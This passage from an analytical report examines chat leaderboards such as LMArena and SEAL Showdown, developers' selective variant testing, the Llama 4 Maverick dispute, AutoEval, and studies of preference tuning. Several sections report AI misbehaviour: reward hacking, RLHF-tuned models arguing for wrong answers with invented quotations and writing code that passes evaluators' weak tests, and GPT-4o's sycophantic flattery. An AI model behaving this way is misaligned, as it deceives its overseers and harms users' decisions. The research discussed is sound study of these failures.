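Wang and colleagues claimed that their tuned Qwen3-32B matched or exceeded o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 at less than 5% of the inference cost. The scores on these benchmarks broadly support this, although o3-mini stayed ahead on WildBench. But much of the parity existed before NVIDIA's tuning, since the untuned Qwen3-32B already beat Claude and DeepSeek R1 on WildBench, and o3-mini and Claude on MT-Bench. The large gain from tuning was on Arena-Hard v2, where the tuned model's score overlaps with Claude's and DeepSeek R1's within the margins of error.

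The advantage over the Bradley-Terry reward model may also come partly from the new reward model's match with the policy. NVIDIA built the new reward model on Qwen3-32B, the same model as the policy, but the Bradley-Terry one on Llama-3.3-70B. Malik and colleagues had found that a mismatch between a policy and its reward model can ruin a tuning run.

The parity claims in both 2025 papers rest on automated benchmarks, so they are in roughly the same position as Nemotron-70B's claim on 1 October 2024, before there were human votes to compare it with.

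### The Nemotron 3 family

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes NVIDIA's next family of models as a foundation for agents, so a chat win rate would measure only a small part of what they are for. It also reports that training on many kinds of task at once was less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted.

NVIDIA still uses human preferences in training. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning starts with tasks that have checkable answers, moves on to software engineering, and then uses human feedback to improve instruction following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction. For the smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used HelpSteer3, Arena votes and synthetic safety data to train a reward model that generates text before giving a score.

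*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), about a separate line of NVIDIA reasoning models, has the most direct evidence on style. It describes tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with reward models of between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best Arena-Hard score with style control. Smaller ones led to lower Arena-Hard scores and hurt mathematics and coding. This suggests that a sufficiently accurate reward model can produce gains that remain after style control, which moved Nemotron-70B far down the rankings. NVIDIA nevertheless reported Arena-Hard without style control for Nemotron-Cascade 2 the following March.

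By November 2026 the main line had reached Nemotron 3.5 Super. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a training run with a more selective length penalty. An answer lost up to 0.25 of its reward if it ran past 32,768 tokens and scored no better than its group's average. Late in the run, the researchers also added a small general length term.

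## How developers fit their models to the leaderboard

NVIDIA tuned Nemotron-70B to the preferences of its own annotators. A developer that wants a high Arena rank can target the preferences of Arena's voters more directly. It can test many private variants and publish the one voters like best, train on the prompts voters type, or tune against a reward model that predicts their votes.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

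Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames and privately shows them the results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how much developers used this option. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. These records left out private models, so the researchers also used a script to run about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025. The script prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves and voted only for ties. Arena discards such battles, so the script shouldn't have affected the rankings.

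The script found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for images. It also found 14 that it couldn't identify. The counts are approximate because a model's output can name the wrong developer. For example, several models whose output identified them as ChatGPT were part of an experiment by Arena.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after Arena seemed to show Cohere's open model to users less often than proprietary ones. Their co-authors are from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on Arena.

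When a developer submits several models and publishes only the highest score, luck is part of the reason that score is high. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model under different names, and each gets about 2,500 votes. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors, or about 11 points, above the model's true score. In November 2026, 11 extra points would have moved the fifth-ranked model on Arena up to third.

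Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. If the true scores of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest measured score will be about 33 points above their average. About 29 of those points come from real differences and 4 from luck.

Singh and colleagues simulated this by drawing scores at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and keeping the highest. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, although an appendix gives 50 points from twenty. The first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. With a standard deviation of 65, the best and worst of ten variants would typically differ by 200 points, nearly the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and the small Granite model in November 2026. Versions of one model that a developer is considering for release are unlikely to differ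 that much, so the 100-point figure is probably far too high.

Arena objected to the simulation on similar grounds. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the researchers' choice of spread determines the result, and that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error. Arena ran its own simulation with identical models, based on real Arena data, and reported that the best of 50 copies with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points. A formula in Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation that overstates the gain. The exact calculation gives about 14, so the two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone differ by only a few points.

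Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree mainly about the real differences between variants. Arena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any lasting gain must come from a better model. This is fair if "better" means preferred by Arena's voters. But Singh and colleagues note that developers often finish with several candidates that are each good at different tasks, and a clear lead on Arena can decide which one they release. A developer that tests many variants can also outrank a rival that submits only one, even if the rival's models are better on average, so the ranking partly reflects how many variants each developer tested.

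Cohere also tested the effect on Arena. It submitted two identical copies of its small Aya Vision 8B model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the paper had left out the confidence intervals, which were about 20 to 27 points on either side, so the two scores were consistent. That's correct, but a developer could still publish only the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. This is only one pair, and with intervals of similar width, much of the 38-point gap could also be luck.

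### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also said that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues list six for Cohere and say that the company had submitted none before the study. They found no private models from academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew they could test several. Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone may do so, which suggests that its earlier policy hadn't made this clear.

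Arena also corrected the paper's figure for open-source models. An earlier draft put them at 8.8% of the leaderboard, leaving out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licences have restrictions. Arena's figure for all open models was 40.9%. The revised paper counts the two groups separately, with 29.7% of the data going to open-weight models and 8.9% to fully open-source ones. The total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure.

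Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests and to limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires neither. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and Arena gives them the results privately. They can test as many variants as Arena's system has capacity for. Arena's FAQ presents this testing as a benefit to users, who get early access to new models and a say in which ones "move forward".

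To correct for lucky scores, Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In its 2025 reply, it had proposed doing this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. Luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to the new ones, so if Arena counts both and they are equal in number, a lucky gain of 11 points shrinks to about 5.5. The new votes don't reduce an advantage that comes from real differences between variants.

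The policy also addresses a complaint about models that Arena retired without notice. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking, because the questions people ask change over time and a retired model's score still depends on older questions. Arena now keeps a public list of every model it has retired from battles.

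### Training on what Arena's users ask

Private tests also give developers data, because Arena shares the conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve the models. When Arena sends prompts to a public model through the developer's own API, the developer can record every prompt. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers can request only 20% of the data involving that model.

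Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, more than twice the combined share of 41 fully open-source models. Developers also get more data by testing more variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To see how much such data could help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, keeping the amount of training the same and changing only the share of examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, coding and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

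| Share of Arena data in training | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Without Arena data, the model lost about three in four comparisons with Llama. When Arena data made up 70% of its training data, it matched Llama. Most of the gain came from raising the share from zero to 30%. Singh and colleagues didn't optimise the training, and they suspect that large companies have five to ten times the amount of Arena data used in this experiment.

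This could be overfitting to Arena, where some prompts recur. In about 197,000 conversations that Cohere received through Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Training on one month's prompts therefore covers some of the next month's. Arena's users also have unusual interests. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

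But more than 90% of those December prompts did not reappear the next month, even as near-copies, so memorised answers could explain only a small part of such a large gain. The model may have learned something about how people phrase requests and what replies they expect. If the training examples included answers by stronger models, it could also have learned from those. The judge was a language model, so some of the improvement may have been in style.

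Singh and colleagues take the MMLU results as evidence that the gains are specific to Arena, because the scores fell slightly and didn't vary consistently with the amount of Arena data. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so, like SOS-Bench, it can miss improvements in answers to open-ended requests. A better test would have people judge answers to open-ended requests written by people who have never used Arena. If the gain disappeared on that test, it would be overfitting.

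Arena objected that the experiment tested Arena-Hard, which uses no human votes, and so doesn't support any claim about scores on Arena itself. The 112% improvement in the paper's abstract does refer to the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard. Still, training on Arena conversations would probably give a model some advantage with Arena's own voters.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a model that Meta had tuned for conversation led to a public dispute with Arena, parts of which the software developer Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. He quotes the launch announcement for the Llama 4 family, in which Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That score put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version of Maverick for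 download.

Meta had partly disclosed this. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena entry had "Experimental" in its name and that no rule specifically forbade customised versions. But Meta hadn't warned users that the score didn't apply to the downloadable model, and many assumed it did.

Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson, quoted by AiNews, called the entry "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

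Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's battles, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. It was among the models that fell when Arena later tried controlling for tone.

Arena then tested the public version. According to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it was in 32nd place by 11 April, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two versions are from the same family and launched together, so the 30-place difference suggests that tuning for conversation can raise a model's Arena ranking a great deal. The difference doesn't show how much of the experimental version's extra appeal came from style, since that version may also have given better answers in some battles.

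It is also unclear how much Meta gained by choosing among variants. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* states that "one provider" tested 27 private variants before one of its models appeared publicly in second place, a description that matches Meta and Maverick. The other variants' scores are not public, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the published one was far ahead of the rest. Luck alone, worth about a dozen points, probably couldn't account for a fall to 32nd.

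Arena's current rules would make that mismatch harder to repeat. A developer can still get a score for a model shortly before its public release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

### AutoEval, a reward model trained on votes

A developer can also train a reward model on Arena votes and tune its chat model to raise the score, as NVIDIA partly did for Nemotron 3 Nano. In 2026 Arena itself began using such a reward model, in a system called AutoEval, to estimate a new model's Arena Score before people have voted on it.

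Arena trained the reward model on millions of votes. To score a new chat model, AutoEval goes through four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from Arena, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt, and a formula turns the difference between the scores into a fraction of a vote.
4. Arena combines these fractional votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates the new model's Arena Score in the usual way.

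Suppose AutoEval samples the tenant's question along with the short reply. The new model writes the long one, and the reward model scores the long reply 1.5 and the short one 0.7. With two answers, the formula is the Bradley-Terry sigmoid used in reward-model training, so the long reply gets σ(0.8), or 69% of a vote, and the short one gets 31%. No one has to read either reply, and Arena can rank a new model in under an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

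Arena reports that the reward model predicts individual votes 8–10% more accurately than automated judges built on GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models, though these are no longer the newest judges. Arena's explanation is that a general-purpose judge struggles to choose between two strong answers to a hard prompt when their merits differ, while a model trained on votes can still pick up what people prefer.

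To test the final scores, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released after that. The rank correlation with people's votes was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the human scores. In a test with more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their true scores were more than 10 points apart, and always when the gap was more than 15 points.

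Using only later models is a good safeguard, because the reward model can't have learned anything about them in training. But a correlation of 0.98 is less precise than it looks. If Arena calculated it over 40 models, a typical model could still be about two places from its correct rank. That's accurate enough for Arena's suggested use, choosing the most promising models from a large pool before testing them with voters, but not for determining which model is first.

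### What tuning could do to the correlation

Arena's test shows how well AutoEval ranks models that developers had tuned in other ways. It doesn't show what would happen if developers tuned their models against AutoEval or something similar, so what follows is inferred from the experiments on overoptimisation.

Without access to Arena's reward model, a developer could still train a similar one on the Arena votes available to it, and the two would probably share some errors. Suppose both score an answer 0.1 higher than voters' choices justify if it ends with a summary. A chat model tuned to end every answer with a summary would gain 0.1 on AutoEval, or about 17 points on Arena's scale, without winning any more votes. That gain is larger than the 15-point gap beyond which AutoEval made no mistakes in Arena's test.

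Some developers would probably exploit a reward-model error more than others, which would lower the rank correlation. If they all exploited it equally, their AutoEval scores would rise together and the correlation would stay high. Models would first be misranked near the top, where a few points separate one place from the next. The correlation might fall only slightly if the reward model's errors are small or hard for a policy to find.

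Choosing between variants could have a similar effect without tuning. Testing 50 variants on voters takes at least 50,000 votes at Arena's minimum of 1,000 each, but AutoEval could score hundreds of variants without any votes. Picking the highest-scoring variant would favour those that benefit from the reward model's mistakes, as best-of-*n* sampling does with individual answers.

Human votes would expose much of this, because a model that had exploited AutoEval would start too high and drop as votes came in. Arena could then train the next reward model on those votes. It has to keep updating the reward model anyway, because what users consider a good answer changes over time.

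### Arena's paid evaluations

Arena now earns its money from the developers it ranks. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. In its announcement, it said it hadn't settled on a business model but knew AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". That September Arena, then named LMArena, launched a paid product called AI Evaluations. According to the company, customers get detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback, along with samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times.

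The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the second figure is recent sales projected over a year, not subscription revenue. Investors valued the company at nearly $2 billion in January 2026.

Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says the company competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Scale AI and Surge, which supply human feedback for training. So a developer can pay Arena for its users' feedback, use that feedback to improve a model, and then enter the model in a ranking based on the same users' votes. The model may have really improved, but its public score is no longer an independent check on the improvement.

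Arena also has a conflict of interest, because its customers want to rank highly. Arena promises to evaluate all models by the same method, whether or not the developer is a customer, and offers flexible pricing to non-profits and developers of open models. None of the evidence here shows that paying customers get better ranks. Outsiders can check part of the process, because Arena has published its ranking code and releases some of its votes. But Singh and colleagues found that the released data leaves out private battles, so outsiders can't use it to see how many variants a developer tested or how the unpublished ones scored.

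## Where preferred answers and useful answers part

Even if no developer tested variants in private or trained on Arena's conversations, a chat ranking would still be an average of which answers voters liked shortly after reading them. A lower-ranked model may work better for someone with unusual needs. Someone who shares the voters' tastes exactly can still be badly served if the answers they like are wrong or lead to a bad decision.

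### How far individual users agree with the ranking

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall ranking based on everyone's votes. They started with a public dataset of 13,383 users and kept only those who had voted at least 25 times. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one, leaving out any model the user had never judged.

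With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04, and 66 of the 115 users were below 0.1. With Elo ratings, the average was 0.43. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users and misleading for some.

Both averages come from the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain the gap between them. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it seems more likely that it is unreliable with so few votes. The average user entered 59 different prompts. At one vote per prompt, each model took part in about six battles, or two or three for a user with the minimum of 25 votes. If a model has won all its battles, its best-fitting Bradley-Terry strength is infinite, however weak its opponents were. If two groups of models never met, the votes don't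 determine which group is stronger. Software still returns a number in these cases, but the number depends on the software's settings. Elo moves a score by less than 32 points per battle in this study, so a model that won its only battle stays close to its starting score. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry as the more stable of the two methods, which is true for a public leaderboard with a huge number of votes, but Elo is probably more stable with 25.

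Even 0.43 may understate how much people agree. Suppose all 115 users had the same average taste, and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points. With six battles per model, the random error in each score would be about 140 points, and the personal rankings would correlate with the true one at about 0.58. With two or three battles per model, the correlation would be about 0.41. This calculation is rough, and real users surely differ somewhat, but the Elo result is close to what complete agreement would produce. A better test would split each user's votes in half and compare the resulting rankings. If the two rankings aren't similar, we can't tell from the votes what that user prefers, let alone whether it differs from what others prefer.

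Differences between topics are easier to measure, because researchers can pool the votes of many people. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, took 135,634 Arena judgments from April to July 2025, covering 53 models, and sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader categories. The models' ranking changed from one category to another. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, so the overall ranking leans towards what developers want and is less useful to someone choosing a model for other work, such as writing a novel.

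More than 1,000 of the prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues consider many of these choices arbitrary. Some voters may have liked one model's greeting better, but that would be an odd reason to choose a model to work with. Greetings make up only about 1% of the data, so they can't much affect large gaps in the ranking.

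The researchers also built a leaderboard that re-ranks models according to the topics a user chooses. They tried it with only ten practitioners, but the idea is promising because a novelist could draw on everyone's votes about fiction instead of a few dozen of their own.

### A ranking with different users and prompts

In September 2025 Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, a rival to Arena. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains how it collects votes. People chat with a model of their choice in Scale's app, which occasionally offers a comparison. A user who accepts sees two anonymous replies to the latest message, one from the model they were already using and one from a competitor. They choose one, or mark both as good or both as bad. The conversation then continues from the winning reply.

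The prompts are more ordinary than Arena's. Coding accounts for 12.4% and reasoning for 4.0%, although Scale's categories differ from those of Jung and colleagues, so the two sites' figures aren't exactly comparable. By a language model's rating, most prompts need no more than a high-school or undergraduate education. The users are not a cross-section of the public. Their median age is 31, and 88.6% have been to college. (Scale also reports that more than half hold an advanced or professional degree, but its "professional" category includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job.)

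On 20 September 2025, GPT-5 Chat was first with 1113 points and Claude Opus 4.1 was second with 1094. Scale had entered two versions of three Claude models, one that answered directly and one that used extended thinking (reasoning at length before replying). The direct version scored higher for all three models, by about 26 points for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and by about 42 for Sonnet 4. With a 26-point lead, a model is expected to win about 54% of the votes against the lower-scoring one.

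This is surprising, since reasoning usually improves a model's results on difficult tests. Part of the reason is that few of the prompts were hard. When the two versions of a Claude model were compared directly, thinking helped on the harder prompts but made little difference on the easier ones.

Scale's corrections explain more. Like Arena, Scale accounts for style by adding length and Markdown formatting to its Bradley-Terry regression, but it also adds the time a reply takes to load. The table shows how each correction changed the models' ranks. Models can share a rank, as they could under Arena's old system.

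| Model | No correction | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
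| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Without any correction, the thinking and non-thinking versions of Opus 4.1 tied for second place, and those of Opus 4 tied for sixth. Only Sonnet 4 did better without thinking. Correcting for either loading time or length alone put all three non-thinking versions ahead of their thinking counterparts.

The correction for loading time is questionable. Scale found that users tended to prefer the slower reply. It suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of care, but accepts that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Thinking is an obvious candidate, because it makes a reply slower and sometimes better. The regression can attribute that improvement to the delay, and the correction then removes points that came from better replies. So the final ranking is weak evidence that people prefer models that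 don't think first. The uncorrected ranks are better evidence for a more modest claim, that these users didn't much notice the benefit of thinking on everyday questions.

Length had a strong effect on the votes. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers were among the longest, ranked first before the correction and fourth after it.

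Formatting caused a different problem for two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which often returned text without Markdown through OpenAI's API. Scale showed that text to users unchanged. Correcting for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. Some of o3's low ranking therefore came from formatting that a developer could change simply by asking for Markdown in the instructions.

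Scale AI also promises not to share the votes behind the ranking with outsiders, and to withhold similar data until it is at least 60 days old. Developers therefore can't train on current votes, as they can with Arena's, but older data of the same kind could still help them.

### Approval and correctness

Scale's and Arena's voters choose the reply they like. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues instead studied people paid to decide whether an answer is right, and tested whether preference tuning could raise their approval without making the answers more accurate.

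The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a small model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and they could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions. The researchers tuned the models with PPO and had people judge answers from before and after tuning to 250 questions per task, without being told which version had written each answer.

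The experiment used three rewards. Two came from reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of the task's tests. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

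| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before tuning | Wrong answers accepted after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so they weren't getting lazier. The tuned reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing. The tuned model's programs were harder to follow, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the tuned model's program passed 26.8% of the task's full set of tests and the original model's passed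 58.3%, but the evaluator accepted only the tuned model's.

Much of this evidence has since come into doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the reading experiment and noticed that their tuned model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The training code cut passages off after a few hundred tokens, though they averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct.

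Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. They had also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering, so they ran another version with those changes but the original restrictions on the text. Accuracy hardly improved, which is good evidence that the missing text had prevented the model from learning to answer correctly.

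But the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. In the further version, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the policy and the reward model were again missing most of the passage. This suggests that the older model or the lack of reasoning mattered too, although Chandna and colleagues claim at one point that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. They also didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they tested only one of the three setups.

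A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many developers can't afford to train on long texts and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. People do often judge answers without checking the source, but the evaluators in this study had the passage in front of them. The original paper also presented the setup as standard practice, without mentioning that the reward model lacked the passage.

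The programming result holds up better. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The experiment used no preference model, however, so it is only indirect evidence about preference tuning. Instead, the researchers designed the reward to imitate the students in a pilot, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the policy learned to pass the kind of check that people make.

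Approval is still a fairly good sign of correctness. In the programming task, evaluators' judgments correlated at 0.49 with the results of the full tests, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. The repaired reading experiment is stronger evidence, because a reward model trained on ordinary Arena votes raised accuracy by 23 points on a task that has nothing to do with style. Arena's founders also defend the votes in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), where they describe analysing users' prompts and preferences to check that the prompts were diverse and the votes of good quality. They run the site, but the repaired experiment supports them independently. Together, this evidence suggests that tuning on preferences tends to improve accuracy when the model can find the right answer, and that persuasion becomes a larger worry when it can't.

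### What people like now and what is good for them later

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains these updates on several reward signals, including signals for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal probably made this worse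 because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the update's release, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

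By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

OpenAI changed several things at once and published none of the test results, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed. But the episode is relevant to chat rankings. An A/B test is in some ways better than an Arena vote, because it records how people use a model as well as which answer they choose, yet here it favoured a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

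Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured what flattering answers do to the people who read them. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In all of the chosen posts, the forum's verdict was that they had. Eleven leading models nevertheless affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. (A language model classified the replies, and the percentage leaves out those that took no clear side.)

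The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
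|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare people who got the sycophantic reply with those who didn't. Repair included apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

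The damage came from what the reply endorsed. Warm, informal wording had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends, and neither did believing that a person had written the reply. Neither style control nor Arena's experimental correction for tone would reverse a vote that a flattering answer had won by agreeing with the user. If the tenant had left the flat filthy and asked whether the landlord was being unreasonable, a plain, short, neutral "yes" could win the vote and make it harder for the two of them to settle.

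Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after a single conversation, so they don't know who went on to apologise. Nobody else judged the disputes in the live chats, and some participants may have been right. They compared sycophantic replies with non-sycophantic ones, not models before and after preference tuning, so the experiments can't show that tuning caused the flattery. They argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy if users prefer it, which is plausible given the ratings and fits OpenAI's experience with the thumbs data.

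### A good answer and a finished task

Arena voters usually judge a single reply, and users of Scale's app also compare one reply at a time, even though their conversations continue. This disadvantages some useful replies. The short reply to the tenant asks where they live, which helps only if they answer and the next reply gives the right law for that town. A voter comparing the two opening replies has to guess how the rest of the conversation would go.

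The person using the model can also make mistakes. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial in which members of the public read medical scenarios and decided what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used any sources they liked. The models usually identified a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so much less often, and no more often than the control group. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms, and some didn't take up the model's correct suggestions.

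The trial compared people with and without a chatbot and didn't vary how developers had tuned it, so poor preference tuning may have had nothing to do with the result. It does show that a model's accuracy when given a complete description can poorly predict how well people do with its help. Arena's prompts come from real users, who leave out details as people normally do, but those users vote on whether a reply looked good, not whether they made the right decision afterwards.

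### Measuring results instead of approval

Experts can catch errors that ordinary voters miss, especially if they have time. In the reading experiment, panels of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers, while the evaluators had three minutes. But experts are expensive, and their rubrics only cover what they thought to include. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong before they could have written a criterion for it. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B tests look good. That makes it easier to act on an expert's doubts, but outsiders can't check a tester's judgment the way they can a published score.

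Another option is to measure whether the task got done. This works well for programming, where the tasks in Wen and colleagues' experiment had an average of 34 tests each. But the reward in that experiment also measured task completion, by checking whether a program passed two tests, and training on it produced programs that failed the rest. An outcome measure has to be much harder to satisfy by accident than the shortcut it replaces. Many chat requests have no such measure, because the user wants an explanation or help thinking through a problem.

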